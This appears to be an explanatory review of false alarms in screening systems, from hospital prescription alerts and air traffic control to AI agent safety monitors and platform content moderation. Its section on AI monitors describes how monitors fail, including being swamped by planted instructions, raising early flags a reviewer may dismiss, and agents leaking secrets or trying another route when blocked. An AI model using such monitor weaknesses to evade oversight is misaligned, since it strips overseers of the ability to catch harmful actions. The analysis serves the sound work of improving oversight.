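Song and Wolfe (2026) tested whether a warning sound helps people find hazards in dashboard camera video. The sound sped up responses when a hazard always followed it. When the researchers added false alarms and made hazards rare, as they are on real roads, the benefit disappeared, whether the warnings were 80% or 50% reliable. A screen can thus stop helping its user even when it is 80% reliable.

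Air traffic control provides the main evidence on the other side. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts from real air traffic, each warning that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Of these, 45% were false, with rates from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, also found no link between a centre's false-alert rate and aircraft actually coming too close.

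Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They watch the same traffic on radar, so they can see whether an alert is true and often don't need it. This may explain much of the difference from the laboratory. In another series of experiments, most participants ignored many alarms when no more than half were valid, but the effect shrank greatly once they could check whether an alarm was true. It shrank whether checking was easy or laborious, although a heavy workload from other tasks affected the result.

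The controllers' alerts were also far more reliable than those on a children's ward, where about one alarm in a hundred was actionable. Other air traffic systems are less reliable. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace were false. Wickens and colleagues' finding may not apply to such systems.

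The evidence suggests that false alarms do the most damage when people have other work to do and no quick, independent way to check an alarm. A doctor who knows the patient well can often check a drug alert from memory, while a nurse in another room has to walk to the bedside to check an alarm.

### Tiered alerts, fewer repeats and pharmacists

Hospitals have tried several ways to reduce the burden of alerts, but most studies measure only whether clinicians accept more alerts. Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, just five assessed what happened to patients. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that the evidence for tiered alerts comes from single hospitals.

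Tiered alerts reserve the strongest interruption for the most serious problems. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. A reminder only notifies the doctor. After a warning, the doctor must revise the prescription or give a reason for keeping it. A mandatory alert is a hard stop, so the doctor must revise the prescription. In 2024, the system flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions, or nearly 5% of the total.

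| Tier | Flagged prescriptions | Prescriptions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The tiers covered different problems, so the figures don't show how doctors would respond to the same alert in another tier. Still, the gap between 1% and 54% suggests that having to give a reason makes doctors reconsider, or at least makes revision the easier option. The reminders look like a poor use of doctors' attention, because they made up 42% of all flags and changed almost nothing, though some may have informed a later prescription.

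Tang and colleagues count every withheld prescription as a success, so readers cannot work out the system's false-positive rate from their results. This omission matters most for the mandatory tier, as Strom's trial shows, though the Shanghai hospital used that tier for fewer than 3% of flags.

A change to one of the hospital's rules shows that adding alerts does not necessarily lower the share that doctors act on. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a nasal spray prescribed to children aged 3 to 11. Flags for the spray rose from 2–4 a month to 3,022 in May, and over the year doctors withheld 85% of the prescriptions that the rule flagged. The share of all flagged prescriptions that doctors withheld rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. A dose is easy to correct, but doctors rarely withdrew a prescription when the system objected to its purpose (1.7%). By December, the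 overall share had fallen to 33%, close to what the trend before April would have predicted, though that trend is based on only three months.

Ancker and colleagues recommend reducing repeated alerts, but they didn't test this. The closest result they cite comes from a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could fall this much without pharmacists paying more attention. Suppose they accept 7 alerts in 100, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They now accept the same 7 out of 50, or 14%, so the override rate is 86%. Removing useless alerts still saves time, but to show that it reduced fatigue, the hospital would need to find that pharmacists caught more of the important problems.

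Another approach is to send disputed alerts to a pharmacist. In the Shanghai system, if a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription after a warning, the case went to a pharmacist who was online. If the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went through. Pharmacists received only 1,384 cases, about 1% of all flags.

Doctors withheld 17.6% of the flagged prescriptions that went to a pharmacist, compared with 33.2% of the others. The pharmacists' cases were those in which the doctor had already decided to go ahead, so a fairer comparison is with other prescriptions for which the doctor had given a reason. Doctors withheld only about 2% of these, assuming that every case sent to a pharmacist came with a reason, as the procedure required. Pharmacists may have received different kinds of case, but the gap is large enough to suggest that their review had some effect.

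The pharmacists approved about 80% of the prescriptions they decided on. If their quick judgments were sound, most of these overrides were correct and the warnings were false alarms. Doctors accepted 160 of the pharmacists' 220 disapprovals and rejected the other 60, and nearly all of those 60 prescriptions went ahead. The time limit kept false alarms from delaying patients for long, but it also let 21% of cases pass the pharmacist's stage without a decision.

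## AI safety monitors and the people who review their flags

In the Shanghai hospital, pharmacists judged the warnings that doctors disputed. Some AI developers divide the work in a similar way. A screen, which they usually call a monitor, reads the record of an agent's work, and people examine the cases it flags. The record contains the user's request, the agent's actions and the output of its tools. If the monitor reads the record only after the work is done, a false alarm wastes only the reviewer's time and perhaps some of the attention they would have given to the next flag.

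### How many alarms are false

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms that four monitors raised on two collections of labelled records. They found that 239 of the alarms were false.

| Collection | Monitor | Alarms | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 (2B) | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
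| TraceSafe | AgentDoG (4B) | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |

Yan and colleagues call the last column a false-positive rate, but it is one minus precision.

A higher threshold would not solve the problem, because true and false alarms received similar scores. When a true alarm was compared with a false one, the monitor had scored the true one as more dangerous only about 55% of the time on average, barely better than guessing.

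Two of the same monitors did much better on a third collection, Agent-SafetyBench, where the share of false alarms was 8.8% for AgentDoG (4B) and 26.1% for Granite Guardian. The monitors had not changed, so the difference must come from the records.

Harm is far rarer in ordinary use than in a test collection, so precision would be much lower. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both error rates for several monitors, so their precision can be calculated at other base rates. In the table, the first two columns of figures are measured and the rest are calculated.

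| Monitor | Safe examples flagged | Unsafe examples caught | Precision if half are harmful | Precision if 1 in 100 is | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (4B) | 73.5% | 98.8% | 57% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| ShieldAgent | 57.7% | 96.4% | 63% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| TS-Guard | 5.6% | 74.7% | 93% | 12% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 1.1% | 22.2% | 95% | 17% | 2.0% |

If one record in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers using AgentDoG would read about 740 false alarms for every true one. With the general model they would read about 50, but that model misses 78% of the harmful records. Real monitors may do better, because everyday records are probably easier to judge than test cases, many of which researchers designed to be difficult.

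### What sets off false alarms

Zheng and colleagues developed StepGuard, one of the four monitors above. They read all 307 false alarms it raised on five test sets and assigned each to one main cause.

| Cause | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
| Suspicious context that the agent handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
| Poor work mistaken for a safety problem | 64 | 20.8% |
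| Authorised action outside the system | 10 | 3.3% |
| Broad but authorised task | 5 | 1.6% |
| Other | 15 | 4.9% |

Zheng and colleagues included harmless uses of sensitive tools, such as payment services and the command line, in StepGuard's training data so that the monitor wouldn't treat the tool itself as a sign of danger. Harmless uses of these tools were still the largest source of false alarms. A monitor without such training might do worse.

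The second cause is easiest to see in an example that StepGuard judged correctly. A user asked an agent to publish a trading signal for Tesla shares and added an instruction to ignore the data and announce that the company was under investigation for fraud. The agent published only the signal. A monitor that reacts to the instruction will flag this record even though the agent did nothing wrong.

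Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how monitors respond when an agent refuses. They took records in which an agent carried out a harmful request in stages, cut each one just before the agent first committed to something harmful, and added a refusal. With most of the underlying models, monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these records. A monitor that judged the whole conversation typically gave the refusal itself a suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. Whether these flags are false alarms depends on the reviewer's job. They are useless to a reviewer checking whether the agent misbehaves, but one looking for users with harmful aims may want to see them.

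The false alarm rate also varies with the type of risk. On Agent-SafetyBench, Yan and colleagues found that 54% of alarms about misinformation or unsafe information were false, compared with 9% to 14% for five other risks, such as data leaks and property loss. Misinformation and unsafe information accounted for about half of all false alarms. People can check fairly easily whether an agent leaked a password, but they may disagree about whether a statement is misleading, so some of the alarms counted as false may reflect disputed labels.

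More training can reduce false alarms, but it usually also makes a monitor miss more unsafe examples. After its first round of training, StepGuard flagged 30.7% of safe examples and missed 8.9% of unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues then trained it further, giving more weight to whichever kind of example it was judging less accurately. False alarms fell to 21.6% and misses rose to 13.6%. On 100 hand-checked records from a separate collection, the final version flagged 12 of the 50 safe ones and missed 6 of the 50 unsafe ones.

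### Ranking the alarms that are probably false

The monitors' scores separate true and false alarms poorly, so Yan and colleagues built a second model that ranks the alarms, starting with those most likely to be false. A reviewer checks as many as time allows, and the rest stay in force. This would help most when developers want examples of a monitor's mistakes, or when an alarm delays someone's work, since the reviewer can let the work proceed if the alarm is false.

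The method needs no labelled alarms. It starts with 40 records that the monitor passed and someone verified as safe, along with a few hundred unlabelled alarms. A model trained to tell these two groups apart could learn to imitate the monitor, including its mistakes, because the monitor passed every record in the first group and flagged every record in the second. False alarms are safe records that the monitor flagged, so looking for alarms that the model finds similar to the 40 safe records could miss them.

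To address this, Yan and colleagues first shift the numerical representation of each safe record towards the boundary between what the monitor passes and what it flags, so that the record looks more like a false alarm. If this requires a large shift, they rely more on the original representation. Training pushes alarms below safe records in the ranking, so they weaken that push for alarms that could plausibly be safe. They then train three models from different random starting points, because each produces a somewhat different order, and train a final model to reproduce the median ranking. Finally, they adjust the order by comparing groups of similar records.

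The table shows how many false alarms a reviewer would find among the 510. The first row is calculated, and the measured rows are averages of three runs, which is why they contain decimals.

| Order of review | First 27 alarms (5%) | First 52 (10%) | First 104 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.6 | 24.4 | 48.9 |
| Monitor's own score | 12 | 24 | 50 |
| PULDA, the best existing method of this type | 17 | 31 | 53.3 |
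| A small language model judging each record again | 18 | 28 | 50 |
| New method | 22.7 | 37 | 65 |

When reviewers check only the first 5% of the queue, the new method finds a third more false alarms than PULDA and nearly twice as many as the monitor's own score, which does no better than a random order. The gain is mostly at the top of the queue. Over the whole queue, the method ranks a false alarm above a true alarm in about 62% of pairs.

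On Agent-SafetyBench, where only 16% of 4,054 alarms were false, the first 5% of the method's ranking contained 94 false alarms, compared with 34 in a ranking by the monitor's score. More than half of the alarms in the method's first 5% were true, so an operator who dismissed them automatically would discard many real warnings. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only for human review.

In deployment, the proportions of true and false alarms would be reversed. If 99% of alarms are false, a reviewer will find many false ones in any order but needs help finding the few true ones. The tests don't show how well the ranking would help with this.

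### How a review budget fixes the threshold

Suppose an office's agents produce 10,000 records a day and its staff can read 200 of them, or 2%. To set the threshold, the operator runs the monitor on a sample of records known to be harmless and picks the lowest score that no more than 2% of them reach. The operator can leave harmful records out of the calculation because they are so rare that nearly all flags will fall on harmless ones. Pramod and colleagues recommend this over choosing a target for precision, because precision measured on a test set would not carry over to actual use.

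Some monitors can't meet a given budget at any threshold. A monitor that scores records from 1 to 10 has a limited number of possible thresholds, even if it averages several scores. If it gives the top score to 15% of harmless records, a threshold of 10 flags 1,500 of every 10,000 harmless records, and the only stricter option is to flag nothing. Pramod and colleagues call the share of harmless records that get the top score the saturation floor.

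The staff could still read a random 200 of the 1,500. But if the monitor also gave its top score to 90% of harmful records, they would catch only about 12% of all harmful records (0.9 × 200/1,500), because the score would not show which of the 1,500 were harmful.

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors at a 10% budget on planted instructions and on split requests, in which the user divides a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. The table shows the share of harmful records the monitors caught with one underlying model, Gemma 4.

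| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split requests | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message | Agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| Whole conversation | Intent of the tasks together | 95.6% | Can't meet the budget (floor 63%) |
| Whole conversation | Agent's latest action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| User's messages and tool output | Whether the goal is harmful | 94.4% | Can't meet the budget (floor 86%) |

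The second and fourth monitors did well on split requests but were useless against planted instructions. Both score the content of the conversation, which includes the planted instruction whether or not the agent obeys it. In the harmless records for this test, the agent received the instruction and ignored it, so both monitors gave high scores to harmless and harmful records alike. The third monitor receives the same conversation as the second but scores what the agent does, and it caught nearly everything.

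A budget of 10% is generous, since it would mean reading 1,000 of the office's 10,000 records every day. A monitor that meets this budget may have a floor well above 2%.

A true alarm can also look false to the person who receives it. In each harmful record, Pramod and colleagues marked the period from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal. The second monitor in the table flagged nearly all split requests, but its first flag fell within this period in at best 16.6% of them. Most of the other flags came too early. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found that they often concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A reviewer who opened such a record at that moment could reasonably dismiss the flag before the harm occurred.

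### Flags per action and per task

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured false alarms per action and per task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and writes a plan. The plan lists the tools the task should need, the order of certain steps, and some details, such as an email's recipient. Ordinary software then flags any tool call that doesn't fit the plan.

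In 76 harmless tasks, the auditor flagged 73 calls (26.5%), which fell in 31 tasks (40.8%). The flags clustered within tasks. If they had been independent and every task had had the average of about 3.6 calls, about two thirds of tasks would have had at least one flag. A plan that leaves out a necessary tool leads to a flag each time the agent uses that tool.

Clustering also limits how much a second review can reduce false alarms. Shavit sent the flagged calls to another language model, which could clear those that the task required. The share of harmless calls flagged fell by about a third, to 17.5%, but the share of tasks with at least one flag fell by only a sixth, to 34.2%, because a single remaining flag is enough to mark a task. The second model wrongly cleared 1 of 238 flagged calls that served an attacker.

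Shavit made a simpler change that had a larger effect, exempting calls that only looked something up in the user's own data. These calls accounted for 32 of the 73 false alarms. Shavit reasoned that an attacker gains nothing until the agent changes or sends something.

| Version of the auditor | Harmless calls flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Attacks that still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 26.5% | 40.8% | 3.0% |
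| Lookups exempt | 14.9% | 32.9% | 3.0% |
| Lookups exempt, second model | 10.9% | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| The same, without rules on order | 7.6% | 21.1% | 5.3% |

Without any defence, 45.7% of attacks succeeded. That figure and the last column come from logs of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. They also assume that an agent doesn't try to get around a block. In a small trial with the newer GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence. An auditor watching such an agent would have few successful attacks to prevent but could still flag a fifth or more of harmless tasks.

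Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found clustering in longer tasks. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent asked for the secret over up to 20 rounds. The monitor was a small classifier that read the first agent's internal activity before each message or action. Raghav set its threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, in which nobody asked for the secret.

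In new episodes, the monitor caught 31 of 38 leaks, and 24% of its flags pointed to a real leak. Harmless episodes, in which the agent never gave in, had a median of 23 calls. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 5% of calls, 69% of these episodes would have received at least one flag. The measured figure was 59%, so the errors departed modestly from independence.

The false-alarm rate per call determines the workload when every flag sends a single call to a reviewer, while the rate per episode determines how much work is lost when a flag stops the agent. If reviewers open the whole record instead, they can deal with several flags at once when those flags cluster in the same record. The plan-based auditor's 73 false alarms would give them 31 records to read.

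Raghav also tried a threshold strict enough to stop only about one harmless episode in twenty, but it caught just 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. Such a threshold was also hard to set, because one chosen on the training episodes to meet the same target stopped 29% of the new harmless ones. Requiring a second monitor to agree before stopping the agent didn't help, as the best pair caught 9 leaks. Raghav concludes that flags should go to a reviewer with different information, such as a person or a check on the drafted message. Shavit's second model helped even without extra information about the agent's surroundings, perhaps because the fixed rules it reviewed were so crude.

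### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI has published figures from the monitor it uses on its internal coding agents. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of the agents' records in about five months, up to March 2026. Around 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from tests in which staff deliberately tried to provoke misbehaviour. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed the moderate alerts.

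Even if the total was only ten million records, the monitor raised a moderate alert on about one in 10,000. The false-positive rate for moderate alerts can't have been much above 0.01%, roughly a hundredth of the lowest rate in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. OpenAI used a far more capable model, and most of its employees' coding is presumably easier to judge than a test case. The threshold for a moderate alert may also be high, which would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

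A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team could read with care. The published figures don't show how many were false. The deliberate tests added true alarms that ordinary work would not have produced, so precision would have been lower without them.

OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as others, and offers this as evidence that the monitor misses little. This is weak evidence because employees report only what they notice, and they are unlikely to notice the misbehaviour that is hardest for a monitor to detect.

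In the long term, OpenAI plans to have the monitor block actions before they run. At the current alert rate, false alarms would interrupt very few sessions. But the monitor would have to judge actions before the outcome of the work is known, which could increase both false alarms and missed problems. In October 2026, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Monitoring more records will give people more alerts to read unless the alert rate per record falls.

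No other large AI developer appears to have published comparable figures for its own agents, and no one seems to have measured whether the people who review these flags become less careful as false alarms accumulate. Yan and colleagues warn that repeated false alarms erode trust, but they cite research on alarms in general. The closest evidence is Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, in which testers rejected a dangerous command less often after many harmless ones. Those testers were approving their own agent's actions as they worked, whereas a safety team reads flags as its main job and can take longer over each. But a record may run to dozens of messages, so a reviewer can't check a flag at a glance, and the hospital evidence suggests that false alarms do more damage when they can't be checked quickly.

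OpenAI could use its deliberate tests to help settle whether false alarms fatigue reviewers. It knows which of the test records contain staged misbehaviour, so it could mix those into the ordinary queue without telling the reviewers and measure the share they recognise as misbehaviour. A fall in that share after a run of false alarms would be direct evidence of fatigue.

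## Content moderation that removes acceptable posts

OpenAI's monitor raised about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read. Social media platforms screen far more material, and their software often removes a post before anyone has looked at it. Here, the person who posts corresponds to the planner, and the platform's moderation system corresponds to the screen. A false alarm occurs when the platform removes a post that its rules allow.

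### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules and then sends them to human reviewers, who clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. In March 2020, the company sent many reviewers home because of the pandemic. It could either remove only what the remaining reviewers could check, which would leave more harmful videos online, or let the software remove videos that nobody had reviewed. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company let the software remove videos, knowing that some would be acceptable. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

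Under the cost-based threshold rule, this choice makes sense if a missed video does much more harm than a wrongful removal. YouTube also reduced the harm from false alarms by mostly ending strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed.

Tubefilter (2020) reports 11.4 million removals in the second quarter of 2020, up from 6.1 million in the first. (YouTube says removals more than doubled, which implies a lower figure for the first quarter.) Appeals doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. In the table, the figures for late 2019 come from Tubefilter, those for 2022 from Google (2022), and the last row from Google's *Transparency Report*. The upper limits for 2020 follow from YouTube's statement that people appealed fewer than 3% of removals.

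| Quarter | Removed | Appeals | Reinstated | Share of appeals | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | – | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% | – |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | under 171,000 | under 43,000 | 25% | under 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | under 342,000 | under 171,000 | 50% | under 1.5% |
| July–September 2022 | 5.6 million | 271,000 | 29,000 | 11% | 0.5% |
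| A quarter reported by March 2025 | 9.5 million | 482,000 | 72,000 | 15% | 0.8% |

The last column is not an error rate, because most people don't appeal. YouTube would have wrongly removed fewer than 171,000 videos in the spring of 2020 if every wrongful removal had led to a successful appeal, but 5.7 million if the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

The true number probably lies between the two limits. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, so uncontested removals were probably right more often than contested ones. But some people with acceptable videos will have missed the notice or seen little to gain from an appeal, especially if they had no strike to remove. Reviewers also normally clear millions of flagged videos a quarter, and many videos came down without their review that spring, which suggests a number well above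 the lower limit.

YouTube began bringing human reviewers back later that year. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, acknowledged that machines were less precise than people. The lower share of successful appeals in later years is consistent with this change, since reviewers can catch false alarms before a video comes down. However, people also appealed a larger share of removals, about 5%. If the additional appeals were weaker, the success rate would have fallen even if the screening was no more accurate.

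### Meta's decision to remove less

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would narrow its automated enforcement, citing mistaken removals. Its software would still search for illegal content and serious violations such as terrorism, but Meta would rely more on users' reports for less serious ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of posts a day, one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks.

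Meta switched off some of the systems that made too many mistakes and gave others more information. It also raised thresholds and sometimes required more than one review before removing content. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75% on a weekly basis.

A platform can wrongly remove fewer posts without becoming more accurate. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and then halves its removals of both harmful and acceptable posts. It now wrongly removes 75 posts, but its precision is still 85%, and 425 harmful posts that it would have removed stay online.

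EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and that the number of posts it acted on for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. These figures cover a longer period than Meta's count of its mistakes in the United States, but they suggest that some of the drop in mistakes came from removing fewer posts overall.

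Precision is a better test of accuracy. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the company estimates it by having people re-examine a sample of the posts it acted on, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. The measure covers most but not all enforcement actions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The December 2024 estimate implies precision of 80% to 90%, so it has probably improved, though by much less than the American counts alone might suggest.

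Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 posts on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Since nearly all posts are acceptable, the false-positive rate was also below about 0.1%, lower than the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for its coding screen. Meta still counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

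Automation can also spread a single fault across a whole platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period.

### Harmful posts left up

Meta tracks the rule-breaking posts it misses through prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to such posts. In its quarterly reports, Meta describes prevalence as steady, with a few exceptions. One exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook, where the change looks much larger over six quarters than in any single report.

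| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More such posts, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
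| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled, from six or seven views in every 10,000 to about twenty. Meta attributes only the first rise, and only part of it, to its effort to reduce mistakes. The changes in labelling make the later figures hard to compare with the earlier ones, and the company planned to start measuring prevalence with AI in 2026, which may have affected the last figure. The numbers are consistent with narrower enforcement having raised prevalence, but they don't show by how much.

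Reducing false alarms doesn't always increase misses. In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits the drop to large language models that found violations its older systems had missed. Meta's overall precision stayed at about 91% over the same period.

Supporters and critics disagree less about reducing mistakes than about the rules Meta changed at the same time. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, welcomed Meta's recognition of the problem but was unsure whether the plans would work. It argues that people who believe a platform censors their side unfairly may leave for smaller platforms where most users agree with them, and that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. If so, some of the harm from false alarms happens on other platforms, which Meta's figures don't cover.

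EFF, a digital rights group, supported Meta's plan to make fewer mistakes but condemned the company for allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argues that the new rules make Meta's figures an unreliable guide to what happens on its platforms. Meta counts errors against its current rules. Once a rule permits an insult, leaving the insult online no longer counts as a miss, and removing it becomes a false alarm. Users may therefore have seen more of what the old rules prohibited, even though the measured prevalence of hateful conduct held steady. This objection is weaker for violent content, whose measured prevalence rose anyway.

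### Who bears the errors

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The classifiers learned this from their training data, in which human annotators had rated tweets in the dialect as more toxic. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in this dialect.

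Those classifiers are old, but newer models have had similar trouble with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested five language models on reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs. The models did worst on texts that showed signs of coming from someone the slur targets. Neither study measured what a platform removes.

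Official European data are broken down by language, not by dialect or identity. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the share of automated removals that the company later reversed in the first half of 2025. The share was 24.7% for Maltese, 23.1% for Italian and 20.6% for Spanish, but 10.7% for English, 6.0% for Romanian and 5.9% for Slovenian.

Italian has far more speakers than Slovenian but four times the reversal rate, so a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation. Italian users may appeal more often or more successfully. Meta calls the reversal rate only a rough indicator of accuracy, because some restored posts did break the rules and some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

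The reason for removal matters too. The table covers Facebook posts in the EU over the same six months.

| Reason for removal | Removed by software | Complaints per 100 removals | Complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3 | 94% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 24 | 54% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17% |
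| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18 | 16% |

Complaints succeeded most often in two categories where software made nearly all the removals. Spam was an exception, since software removed 99% of it but only 27% of complaints succeeded. The low success rate for hateful conduct could mean that those removals were more accurate, or that the second reviewer made the same disputed judgment as the first.

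Nearly every complaint about the removal of a cybersecurity post succeeded, but people complained about fewer than 3% of these removals. The figures don't show how many of the other removals were wrong.

### Coded words

Some people try to avoid false alarms by using algospeak, which replaces words that might be flagged, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex". For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators. The creators tried to predict how the platform's software would interpret their videos, and they altered words, such as "le$bean" for "lesbian", to avoid removals they considered unjustified. They also had to keep the words recognisable enough for their audience to find the videos.

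Interviews with 19 people can't show how common algospeak is or how many removals it prevents. Users see only the screen's results, so they may avoid words that it would have allowed. Whether or not the screen would have removed a word, the platform records no false alarm when a user avoids it, even if the user writes less clearly as a result.

Algospeak also makes harmful posts harder to find. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts about suicide, of which 100 encourage it and the rest offer support, news or personal accounts. A screen that relies on the usual words for suicide catches 90 of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 990 of the others. If half the posts in each group use "unalive" instead, which the screen doesn't recognise, it catches only 45 harmful posts.

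False alarms can make harmful posts harder to find by pushing other posters to use the same coded word. If only the people encouraging suicide used the word, every post containing it would be harmful. Once half of the other posters use it too, a search for the word returns 4,950 acceptable posts and 50 harmful ones, a precision of 1%.

If the platform adds "unalive" to its screen, the false alarms return and users have a reason to invent another word, much as blocked AI agents try another route. A model that judges the meaning of a whole post could avoid some of these problems, because it can recognise a new word from its context. It would still have to distinguish a support group's posts from posts that encourage self-harm.

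### Appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove or demote their posts or suspend their accounts. The platform reviews the complaint first, and a user who is still dissatisfied can take it to an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally.

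Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that, for the second half of 2025, very large platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million contested decisions. TikTok reversed 46.2%, YouTube 9.6% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. Maynard describes the reversal rate as the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate", but it excludes decisions that nobody contested. YouTube's low rate could reflect accurate removals, many weak complaints or strict review. YouTube also suspended users about 1.5 million times for making unfounded complaints, which may have deterred some people with good ones.

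In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in Europe, received 2.25 million complaints about removals and restored 786,034 posts, or 3.3% of the number removed. If one removal in ten was wrong, as Meta's worldwide sample from later that year suggests, appeals corrected at most roughly a third of the mistakes.

Maynard counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes with a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. He suggests that either only the strongest cases get this far or platforms judge their own decisions too generously.

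Another possible explanation is that a dispute body may decide for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the disputed content. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest such bodies, covers the year to March 2026.

| Decisions by Appeals Centre Europe | Number |
|---|---|
| Against the platform by default | 7,378 |
| Against the platform after review of the content | 1,714 |
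| For the platform after review of the content | 1,193 |

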